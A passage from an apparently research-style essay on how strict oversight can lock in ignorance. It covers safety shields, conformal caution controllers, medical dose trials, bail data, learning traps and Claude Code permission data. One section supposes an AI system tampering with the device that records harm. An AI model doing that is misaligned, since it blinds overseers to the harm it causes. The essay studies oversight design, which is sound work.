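The same worry is serious when the forbidden option is a medical treatment. If a permitted treatment kills a patient, the overseer has a death to investigate, but if the overseer forbids a treatment that would have worked, patients die of their illness and nothing in their records connects the deaths to the refusal. An overseer who tightens the rules after every accident gets no comparable signal to loosen them, so rules that were sensibly balanced at first can become steadily more cautious.

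Refusal can also be irreversible, as it is for those patients. The OECD makes a similar point about global warming, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An overseer who closes off every route to an agent's destruction also incapacitates it in Cohen and colleagues' sense, and they regard this as a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world.

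Defenders of caution can reply that an overseer can often put an upper limit on the loss from refusing an option without observing that loss. In the pump example, the overseer knows that high would save 0.3 per round if it were safe, so refusing it loses at most 0.3 per round. If the limit is low, as it is for the seller who stays at a price of 1, permanent ignorance loses little. If it is high, the overseer has a reason to spend resources on outside evidence. This reply works only for options whose benefits somebody can estimate, so it helps much less with an untested drug, whose benefits may be as uncertain as its dangers.

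### Disasters that nobody can test

Critics can also object that a strict rule gives too much weight to imagined dangers. For any forbidden action, someone can construct a theory that fits all the data and predicts catastrophe. This reverses the red-button argument, in which the agent had to press the button because the eleventh press might lead to heaven. A cautious overseer must forbid that press because it might lead to ruin, and the ten harmless presses before it don't count against either theory.

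Refusing can also be ruled out, because the data so far fit a theory that the pump will explode unless somebody runs it on high by Friday. If any theory of disaster that fits the data is enough to rule out a choice, no choice is left, including doing nothing.

The Bayesian answer is to give such theories very little initial probability, so that the guardrail excludes them. This works for the Friday theory, which is elaborate and arbitrary, but less well for a short theory such as "high settings wreck pumps", which any preference for simple explanations would favor. The overseer then has to check whether the theory has support besides its fit with the data, such as a known weakness in the metal or an accident with a similar pump.

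An overseer should also keep some theories that the data cannot confirm. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories of what an AI system's harm reports mean. Under one, the reports show whether harm has occurred, and under the other, they show only whether a recording device has registered it. The theories make identical predictions while the device works, so data collected during that time cannot favor either. A system that relied only on the second theory might not count tampering with the device as harmful. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories, and it can block even the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. The only direct test would be to let the system tamper with the device, which the overseer has good reason not to do.

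## The view that overseers should license a limited risk

Many unverified actions could do only limited damage, and refusing to try them may lose far more than a trial would. Supporters of licensing therefore want the overseer to permit some of these trials, up to a stated limit on total harm. Sridharan and Yoo's result on tolerated violations shows how this can end lock-in, and doctors already accept such risks in dose-finding trials. An overseer still has good reason never to let a system tamper with the device that records harm.

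### What one trial is worth

Suppose an action gains 10 per use if it is safe and loses 500 per use if it is not. The overseer thinks it is 90% likely to be safe and could use it 1,000 times, and one trial would settle the matter. Judged one use at a time, the action is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41

A short-sighted overseer therefore refuses it. Refusing produces no evidence, so the calculation never changes and the overseer refuses forever. An overseer who looks ahead would use the action 1,000 times if the trial went well and only once if it went badly. On that view, the trial is worth

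0.9 × 10 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 8,950

The gain depends on the overseer being able to stop. If the overseer approved all 1,000 uses at once, for instance by changing the settings of 1,000 machines on the same day, the expected result would be a loss of 41,000.

The more often the overseer could use the action, the less confident they need to be before trying it:

| Possible uses | Probability of safety above which a trial pays |
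|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% |

With 1,000 possible uses, the overseer doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability that the action is safe. Even at 50%, the trial has an expected value of 4,750. The size of the possible loss matters more. At 90%, the trial is worthwhile only if the possible loss is below 90,000, because a 10% chance of losing that much cancels the expected gain of 9,000. The limit is 990,000 if the action is 99% likely to be safe and 10,000 if it is 50% likely. An overseer who cannot put any upper limit on the loss, as with some irreversible errors, cannot use this calculation to justify a trial.

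Trials can also miss harm. Suppose that a trial of a harmful action fails to reveal the harm 18% of the time. If the overseer stops checking after one trial, the license is worth almost nothing, because a harmful action that the trial misses does damage another 999 times. If the overseer checks every use, and each check independently has the same 18% chance of a miss, a harmful action is used only 1.2 times on average and the license is worth about 8,940. Continued checking doesn't help if the misses have a common cause, such as a sensor that cannot detect this kind of harm.

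False alarms are less serious here. If the trial made a safe action look harmful 20% of the time, the license would still be worth about 7,150.

### Exploring beyond a shield

A shield is a safety filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that learns alongside the agent. It allows an action if the agent would still have at least a 95% chance of avoiding harm over the next 100 steps. The shield is initially given the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so it estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience. If an action's risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it.

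The researchers found that this arrangement can lead to lock-in, because the shield treats actions with too little data the same as actions known to be dangerous. To fix this, they let the agent choose at random 5% of the time from all actions, not only the allowed ones.

The experiments covered 21 configurations in five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each. When the agent's random actions were limited to the allowed ones, it generally stopped trying new things once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two others the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones. In one of these environments, the agent had to get around a predator, and in the other it had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it.

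Random exploration did not fully make up for starting without the true probabilities. In the gravity task, the final policy with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 8.27, and 3.9% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that had the true probabilities from the beginning, the reward was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Without any shield, the agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

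Excess caution sometimes made the agent less safe. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the shield's estimates of that route's risk had little uncertainty. The shield then kept the agent on that route because less familiar ones looked riskier, even when a safer one might exist.

The results also show that a limit on risk has to cover a long enough period. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

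Giving the agent a 5% chance of taking a random action at each step is a crude way to license risk. Over 100 steps it takes about five random actions, and the data may have already shown some of them to be dangerous. An overseer could instead limit the random choice to actions that are safe under at least one remaining model. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favoring states and actions that the agent has explored least.

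### Holding losses to a target rate

An overseer can also set an acceptable rate of harm and adjust the agent's caution to match it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a conformal controller, a feedback rule that needs no assumptions about how likely different situations are. Several overseers score each available action, and the controller adds up how far their scores differ from those for a fallback action known to be safe. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

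usefulness − λ × (total difference from the fallback)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. After each step, the controller sets

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, which amounts to one violation in 20 steps.

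Adding up the adjustments over T steps gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT)

There is some level of λ, written λ̄, above which the agent always chooses the fallback and causes no loss. The controller therefore cannot push λ much higher than λ̄, and the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1)/T

If λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 0.8, this limit is 14% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 1,000. If the overseer learns of each loss up to 50 steps late, the limit after 1,000 steps rises by 5 percentage points.

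Overman and Bayati tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that track ethical violations such as deception and theft. A language model played one of the games for 100 steps, ten times under each setting. The violation rates cover only violations that the player could have avoided:

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
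| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates came close to their targets, and at 15% the player earned about as much as without oversight. But separate calls to the same language model detected the violations, so the figures depend on how accurately it judged them.

This method controls how much harm occurs, but it doesn't verify that any particular action is safe. It adjusts a single number and keeps no record of which actions were harmless, so an action's past success doesn't count in its favor. The controller also becomes less cautious after every step without harm, so it tends to use up whatever rate of harm the overseer allows. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. One catastrophe in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.1%, well below any of the targets in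 the table.

### Learning from a few incidents

Earlier research shows that an agent can sometimes find every unsafe option after a limited number of incidents. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins by allowing every option. After each use, the agent learns only whether damage occurred. If the overseer tolerates no damage, the agent drops an option the first time it causes any.

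This rule never discards a safe option, and each unsafe option causes at most one incident. If an option causes damage with probability μ per use, the agent uses it 1/μ times on average before dropping it. With three unsafe options whose probabilities of damage are 50%, 10% and 1%, the average total is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 uses, with three incidents. The option that causes damage least often stays in use longest on average, which is a serious problem if its incidents are disasters.

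The agent needs much more evidence if the overseer tolerates some damage. Suppose the overseer wants to drop options that cause damage more than 10% of the time and keep those that cause it less than 5% of the time. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, in which the agent keeps a running score for each option. An incident raises the score by 0.69 and a clean use lowers it by 0.05. If the agent drops an option when its score reaches 3.0, it has at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping one that meets the 5% standard. But it takes roughly 150 uses, with about 15 incidents, to detect an option whose rate is just above 10%. The test gives no guarantee for options with rates between 5% and 10%.

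Castellano and colleagues extend the method to sequences of actions, where an overseer can allow up to M incidents per sequence. In a sequence, damage may appear several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Their upper bound on learning time grows with this delay and is ten times as high for a nine-step delay as for immediate damage.

An agent may not need to find every unsafe option. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start with a controller that already has a preferred action in each state. A safety rule only has to exclude what they call the critical set, the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's preferred action as the best safe action. The rule can be wrong about actions the controller would never choose.

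In a test of this approach on a simulated hovering craft, the agent started with a cautious estimate of what was safe and took its preferred action, or the nearest one that the estimate allowed. Over 20 episodes it collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final choices differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the range of possible actions, and by at most 10%, even though the safe set it had learned was 43% too small.

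The four failures made up only 2% of the 196 samples, but a fifth of the 20 flights ended in failure. The researchers could start again because the flights were simulated. The result also depends on the controller's preferences staying the same. If the craft gets a new task, actions that nobody needed to check before may become important.

### Terms for a license

These methods suggest that, before the first trial, the overseer should write a license that names the action and the question the trial will answer. The trial must be informative, and its answer must be able to change what the overseer permits. The overseer should also look for a source of evidence with a smaller expected loss. In the worked example, the trial's expected loss is 50, so a reliable report from another operator would be a better choice if obtaining it meant a loss of less than 50.

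The harm should be reversible, or at least something that money or repairs can remedy. A smaller trial can help. If a trial at a tenth of the scale reveals as much and loses only 50 when it goes wrong, the expected loss falls from 50 to 5.

The budget has to limit both the largest single loss and the total. Suppose the overseer has many independent actions like the one in the example and sets a total budget of 2,000. Testing then ends with the fourth harmful action, which comes after 40 trials on average. By then the overseer will have found about 36 safe actions. The budget should also cover all the licenses together, because small chances of an irreversible error add up.

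The overseer should write the stopping rule in advance, because people who want a trial to continue can usually find a reason to excuse an incident. The rule might end the trials after one incident if the harm is serious, or use a sequential test if the overseer tolerates the harm at a certain rate. If harm can appear late, the agent has to wait between trials, or it may repeat a harmful action many times before anyone notices. The license should also expire, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent without evidence to support it.

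Someone has to record every result, including the uneventful ones. Without those records, the overseer can't calculate a rate of harm or move the action into the verified safe set, and another overseer may repeat the same dangerous trial. The license should also name the person or body that can change or end it, which should not be the agent or a company that earns more as the permissions grow.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

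Utah has put many of these terms into practice. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which its AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.

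After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes these reviews as weekly. But according to ABC News, the company says physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a physician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

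How much a clean record can prove depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3% after 100 cases without a failure and about 0.6% after 500. A system that seriously harmed 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without serious harm, but less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

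Even these bounds may be too low. During the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so the absence of harm is evidence about the system and the physicians together. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 receive prescriptions that no physician has approved in advance, and the bound for those 400 is 0.75%.

The 95% agreement target provides more direct evidence about the first stage, although agreement is not the same as safety. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Sampling provides weaker evidence. If one prescription in 200 contains an error and physicians review a tenth of them, the sample will contain about one error for every 2,000 prescriptions issued.

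Relaxing the review of prescriptions from a fixed drug list also does not test any treatments outside the list. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. It cannot prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne, and success with creams will not show whether it could do so safely. The pilot can justify giving the system more independence in using treatments that doctors already prescribe. The state would need other evidence or a separate license to widen the set of treatments.

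An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters who decides. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use and recommended immediate suspension.

State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before it began. They also said that the company had to report every month and that the state's AI policy office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board is only advisory. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's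 *Frequently Asked Questions*, the policy office can grant an agreement only if the head of the agency that regulates the industry also takes part.

The renewal pilot had named decision-makers and a way to stop it, but the dispute was about whom they should have consulted. Nolla Health worked with the medical board before starting the acne pilot, ASCO AI in Oncology reports. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The system may therefore also need federal approval.

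Early data from the renewal pilot were reassuring. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, and the system was generally too cautious, which the state considered good. The state also removed one drug from the permitted list and arranged an outside check of the reported data. The American College of Physicians wants such independent validation before the system renews prescriptions without prior review.

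### Who bears the risk

The calculation of 8,950 adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If each use involves a different person, the first has a 10% chance of losing 500 and a 90% chance of gaining 10, while up to 999 others benefit from what the trial reveals. Taking part is therefore a bad choice for the first person, whose expected loss is 41, even though the group's expected gain is large.

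Those who benefit can partly correct this imbalance by promising to pay the first person 500 if the trial goes badly. The expected payment is 50, a small part of the group's gain. But compensation cannot make up for a death, and it doesn't replace consent. The first person may value their health differently than the overseer does, or may not want to take part.

Participants should therefore know what is uncertain, what harm could follow and who will be checking. In the acne pilot, patients must be adults and give informed consent, and they can message a physician at any time. They also stand to benefit personally, since they get treatment without waiting for an appointment. However, someone who agrees to a trial because they have no other access to care is less free to refuse, and Nolla Health presents the system as a way to reach such people.

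Patients also have to consent to the safeguards that will apply to them. A patient who agrees to use an AI system because two physicians approve each prescription has not agreed to a later stage in which most prescriptions go unreviewed. If the safeguards change during a patient's treatment, the overseer should ask for consent again.

In many trials, the people at risk cannot all give consent. A self-driving car that tries an unverified maneuver endangers other drivers and pedestrians as well as its passengers, and nobody can ask each of them beforehand. Permission then has to come from a public body that answers to them, and that body should have the power to refuse. An overseer can also choose a place where fewer people are at risk, such as a closed track, as long as the result would still apply on the road.

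## Whether lock-in is seen in practice

Supporters of licensed trials assume that refusing a trial can leave an overseer ignorant for good. Defenders of caution can answer that this happens mostly in theorems, because real overseers also learn from other people, other places and accidents. Long-lasting ignorance does occur in medicine, courts and lending, psychology, and control engineering, where people or rules determine which data are available to learn from. But it is rarely as complete as the proofs allow, because somebody could usually have ended it by running an ordinary trial or looking at someone else's results.

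### Finding the highest tolerable dose

Doctors run phase I cancer trials to find the maximum tolerated dose, the one whose rate of toxic reactions is closest to a target such as 20% or 30%. They treat patients one at a time or in small groups, and under many trial designs each new patient gets the dose that currently looks best. Some statisticians regard any other choice as unethical. This rule forbids probing other doses, so trials that use it are a close parallel to strict oversight.

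Suppose the target reaction rate is 30%. A medium dose causes reactions in 20% of patients and a high dose in 30%, so the high dose is the right one. There is a 9% chance that the first two patients on the high dose both react. If they do, the estimated rate for the high dose is 100%, and every later patient gets the medium dose. The estimate for the medium dose settles near 20%, but the estimate for the high dose stays at 100% because nobody receives it again.

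Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) prove in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design can avoid this risk entirely if it must eventually settle on a single dose and the only assumption is that higher doses are more toxic. Suppose two dose curves differ only at dose 3, so that dose 2 is best under the first curve and dose 3 under the second. A design that works under the first curve must stay at dose 2 forever after some run of early results. The same run can occur under the second curve, and readings at dose 2 will then never reveal the mistake, because both curves are the same at that dose.

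A stronger assumption can remove the trap. The continual reassessment method, a widely studied design, assumes that a single unknown number determines the whole dose curve, so each result changes the estimates for every dose. But the method can settle on the wrong dose if the assumed shape is wrong, and the trap returns when there are two or more unknown numbers. In *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) called designs that always use the apparently best dose "best intention" designs, and also found that they can converge to an inferior dose.

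Azriel and colleagues' preferred remedy is to keep using two neighboring doses, one with an estimated rate below the target and one above it. They prove that an older design by Mukerjee, in which patients arrive in pairs and each member of a pair gets a different dose, eventually identifies the right dose. They also propose a randomized version, in which the kth patient treated at a given pair of doses has a 1/k chance of getting the one that looks worse. Over 1,000 patients, about seven or eight would get that dose, but the trial would never completely stop testing it.

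They compared the designs in 10,000 simulated trials for each of several cases. After 50 patients, the results for the continual reassessment method and the paired design were:

| Dose curve and target | Reassessment: right dose identified | Reassessment: patients given that dose | Paired: right dose identified | Paired: patients given that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 20% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 34.1% | 23.9% |
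| Flat, 22% | 26.3% | 21.6% | 32.5% | 26.9% |
| Steep, 20% | 59.3% | 43.7% | 62.0% | 37.5% |
| Steep, 30% | 65.2% | 51.2% | 63.5% | 37.1% |

On the flat curve, where neighboring doses are hard to tell apart, the paired design gave more patients the right dose and identified that dose more often. On the steep curve, it identified the right dose about as often but gave it to fewer patients.

Phase I trials typically have at most about 50 patients. At that size, both designs often fail because there are too few results, and permanent ignorance has little time to have an effect. But a wrong choice of dose can still affect later trials, because they start from the dose selected in Phase I. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* therefore treats the conflict as a trade-off between helping current patients and reducing the chance of a wrong final choice. It studies Thompson sampling,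 which draws one plausible dose curve at random for each patient and uses the dose that is best under that curve. Because the draw is random, a dose that looks poor on little evidence is still tried occasionally.

### Bail and loans

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example to define a difficulty that affects many records of human decisions. The decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so the recorded outcomes do not come from a random sample of cases. Lenders have the same problem, since an applicant they refuse never repays or defaults.

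A judge who decides which defendants to release is in a very similar position to an overseer who forbids actions. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them fail to return. If the judge had released everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on what the 300 who stayed in jail would have done. Even after a million decisions made in the same way, the range would still be 30 percentage points wide.

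A common correction for unrepresentative data is to give more weight to rare cases. If a judge releases one in ten defendants of a certain kind, each one released can stand for ten, but if the judge releases none, there is no case to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in part of the missing data. This can be sensible when the experts are right, but if they share a mistaken fear, the completed data will contain the same mistake.

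Disagreement between overseers can provide evidence about options the stricter one rejects. Suppose a more lenient judge hears 1,000 comparable cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 117 fail to return. The possible failure rate if everyone were released narrows to between 11.7% and 21.7%. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released and 200 more, those 200 account for the 47 additional failures, a rate of 23.5%. Researchers can make such comparisons in New York City because cases reach bail judges there almost at random. It remains unknown whether the 100 defendants whom neither judge releases would return.

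The ignorance therefore lasts as long as everyone refuses the same people. If a city replaced its judges with one fixed algorithm, it would apply the rules more consistently but lose the differences between judges that had revealed some of their mistakes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that people hope to improve. He discusses statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for evaluating such data more carefully and demonstrated in a real criminal justice setting.

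A lender can also obtain the missing outcomes directly, by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it earns 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 1,000 on a default, so lending pays if fewer than 9.1% of borrowers default. It refuses 10,000 people a year because it expects 20% of them to default. If it is right, 400 trial loans will lose about 48,000. If the true rate is 5%, the trial will produce about 20 defaults, and the lender can conclude with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 9.1%. Lending to the whole group would then earn about 450,000 a year.

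The lender has to choose the sample at random, because if it approves only the most promising of the refused applicants, it learns little about the rest. A court has less freedom than a lender to run such a trial, because a released defendant may hurt someone, while the loss from a bad loan is limited and mostly money.

### The hot stove effect

People can also deprive themselves of evidence when no overseer restricts them. People and organizations repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they stop testing options that began badly. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but a learner who underestimates an option avoids it and so doesn't discover the error.

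Suppose an option gains 10 with probability 60% and loses 10 with probability 40%, so it gains 2 on average. A learner who gives it up as soon as losses outnumber gains has a two-thirds chance of abandoning it at some point. One who waits until losses are ahead by three has a 30% chance. If the probabilities are reversed, the first learner drops the bad option after five trials on average and loses 10, while the more patient one needs 15 trials and loses 30. Denrell and March make the general point that slower or less precise learning protects good options from early rejection but also keeps people with bad ones for longer.

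Rich and Gureckis (2015) report in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that this simple form of the effect has been hard to reproduce in the laboratory. They found a stronger version when people had to work out which features of an option mattered. Their 101 participants played beekeepers who could harvest honey from a hive or avoid it. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous. Participants who learned the result only when they harvested later made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who also learned about the hives they had avoided. But the first group did not earn significantly less, partly because some people in the second group kept harvesting from dangerous hives.

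Many participants in such experiments settle on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding every spotted bee. They never get stung, so the rule seems perfect. In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), about 45% of participants ended up with a one-feature rule and only about 20% found the full rule.

The one-feature learner stays in the trap because its belief about spotted bees is correct on average, though the category is too broad. In a later version of the game, a friendly bee is worth 1 point and a dangerous one loses 5. Half of the spotted bees are dangerous, so approaching them indiscriminately loses 2 points on average. An overseer can make the same error by forbidding a whole class of actions after some of them cause harm, when a second feature would have separated the safe ones from the rest.

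Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, tested how much early experience matters, with about 75 participants in each of six groups. When participants saw every result, at most 8% of any group used a one-feature rule in the final test. When they saw results only for the bees they approached, 21% used one if the bees came in random order, and 43% did if the early sequence made one feature look decisive. The researchers designed another sequence to prevent this by showing every kind of safe bee before a dangerous one, but 29% still used a one-feature rule. Among participants with this restricted feedback, those who mainly used a one-feature rule gained about a third fewer points over the game than those who mainly used the full rule.

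### What frees a trapped learner

Trapped learners rarely escape through more practice. Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, cite an earlier experiment in which fewer than 5% escaped despite many further opportunities. They also list remedies that Rich and Gureckis tried without success, including giving each bee in the task distinctive features, making the outcomes partly random and hiding some of the features. Some of these changes made learning worse overall.

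Seeing someone else's choices works better, even without seeing the results. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, paired trapped learners with a computer program that followed a set rule. Hayes and colleagues instead showed them an uninterrupted series of another player's choices. The shares of trapped learners who then found the full rule were:

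| What the trapped learner received | Budiono and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a partner who used the full rule | about 33% | nearly 40% |
| The same, plus a description of the partner's rule | 80% | not tested |
| Choices of a partner who used a different one-feature rule | under 10% | about 30% |
| The same, plus a description of the partner's rule | over 30% | not tested |

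*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono et al., 2025) describes five experiments in which most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the best rule. In the comparison groups, none of the trapped learners who continued alone found the full rule. Each group had only 19 to 32 trapped learners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But describing the rule to learners helped a lot, which suggests that many people who watch a partner cannot work out the rule behind the choices.

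These findings suggest that, if agents are to learn from mentors as proposed, a mentor who explains why an action is safe may help much more than one who only demonstrates it. Even a mentor with a flawed rule can help if its flaws differ from those of the learner's rule. However, more than 15% of the trapped learners who read a description of a different one-feature rule adopted it, and so moved from one trap to another.

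Other results show that the trap depends on the learner and the environment. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children took more risks than adults in a similar game and understood its structure better. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) found that fewer people fell into the trap when losses were frequent. *The road not taken* (2026) found signs of a lasting bias when outcomes were unpleasant, but none when they were pleasant.

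All these learners were free to approach any bee and risked only a few points by doing so, so their ignorance was not lock-in in the strict sense. But overseers are also people who form rules from experience, and they may form false ones too. If an overseer turns a false rule into a prohibition on approaching spotted bees, the rule becomes much harder to correct because nobody is allowed to test it.

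### When quiet operation ends in a burst

Ignorance does not always keep a system safe, as engineers have found with adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting themselves while they run. Such a controller can work smoothly for a long time, suddenly oscillate violently and then become calm again. The control engineer Brian Anderson explained this behavior, known as bursting, in 1985 and returned to it in a later review of failures in adaptive control. The cause is a lack of persistent excitation, which means that the input signals vary too little for the controller to learn how the system it controls behaves.

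In the earlier autopilot example, a correction of u = −kx multiplies each deviation x by 1 − k, so any k between 0 and 2 is safe. Once the system has settled, x and u are both close to zero and the readings are mostly sensor noise. A controller that gradually discounts old data is soon learning mostly from that noise. If each reading loses 1% of its weight per step, the informative start-up data have less than 1% of their original weight after 500 steps.

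The controller's estimates can then drift, and k with them. Nobody notices, because a tiny deviation dies out just as quickly at k = 1.5 as at k = 0.5. But if k reaches 2.2, each deviation is multiplied by −1.2 at every step, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.4 in 20 steps and about 90 in 50 steps. These large swings give the controller informative data, so it corrects its estimates and brings k back into the stable range. The deviations then die out, and the process can begin again.

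The controller's ignorance is temporary in this case because the burst produces the data it lacks. A burst is harmless in a simulation, but in an aircraft or a chemical plant it might destroy the equipment before the controller can use the data. Engineers can prevent bursting with a small permanent test signal, which slightly disturbs normal operation. They can also stop the controller from updating its estimates when the signals are too weak, or keep the estimates within a range known to be safe. The last two remedies work even though they leave the controller ignorant, which shows that ignorance alone does not cause the burst and that the danger comes from continuing to adjust the controller using uninformative data.

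An overseer who permits only a fixed, verified range of k would prevent this kind of burst, unless the machine itself changes. Suppose the overseer permits only k = 0.5 and the effect of each correction slowly increases, so that the next deviation is x + bu with b rising from 1. The loop becomes unstable when b passes 4, even though the controller still follows the approved rule. If the loop is very quiet, the readings may give little warning. An overseer who forbids every test signal to keep the machine steady also loses one way to discover that the approved rule is no longer safe.

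## What is different when the agent is a language model

The controllers in the earlier examples revise their estimates after every reading. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude usually can't do this, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are set during training and normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. If such an agent deletes the wrong file on Monday, it can account for the mistake for the rest of the session, because the record of the session is part of its input. In a new session on Tuesday, it has no record of the mistake unless someone has saved a note for it to read.

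Most of the learning therefore happens around the model. Users edit lists of permitted commands and get used to approving certain requests, automatic reviewers apply their rules, and the developer eventually trains a new model. Lock-in can occur at any of these points. Suppose a programmer's settings forbid an agent from publishing software packages. The programmer never sees what would happen if the agent published one, and so gets no reason to lift the ban. If an automatic reviewer with fixed weights enforces the ban, it will keep blocking attempts for the same reason. And if the next model learns partly from records of past sessions, those records contain no outcomes for the forbidden command, just as court records don't show how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

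This lock-in is weaker than the one in Sridharan and Yoo's theorem, because the programmer can lift the ban at any time without new evidence. Usage data suggest that users often do.

### How users widen permissions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each action. The user could widen its permissions by writing a rule that allowed a type of command, clicking "don't ask again", or switching to a mode that skipped approval requests.

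In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic could not tell whether it asked at the right moments.

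The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was gradual, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust explains part of it and that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The gap is evidence of what models can do, but it does not show that the withheld permissions are safe, because a model that can finish a long task may still do damage along the way.

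Most agent actions have low stakes. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' own systems, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls, often without information about what happened afterward.

Users seem to grant many permissions on little evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some type of shell command (a text instruction to the computer), and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can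 also delete files or send data.

A user who allows all Python programs after watching three harmless ones generalizes much further than SafeOpt would, since the next program may have nothing in common with those three except the language.

### Handing approval to an automatic reviewer

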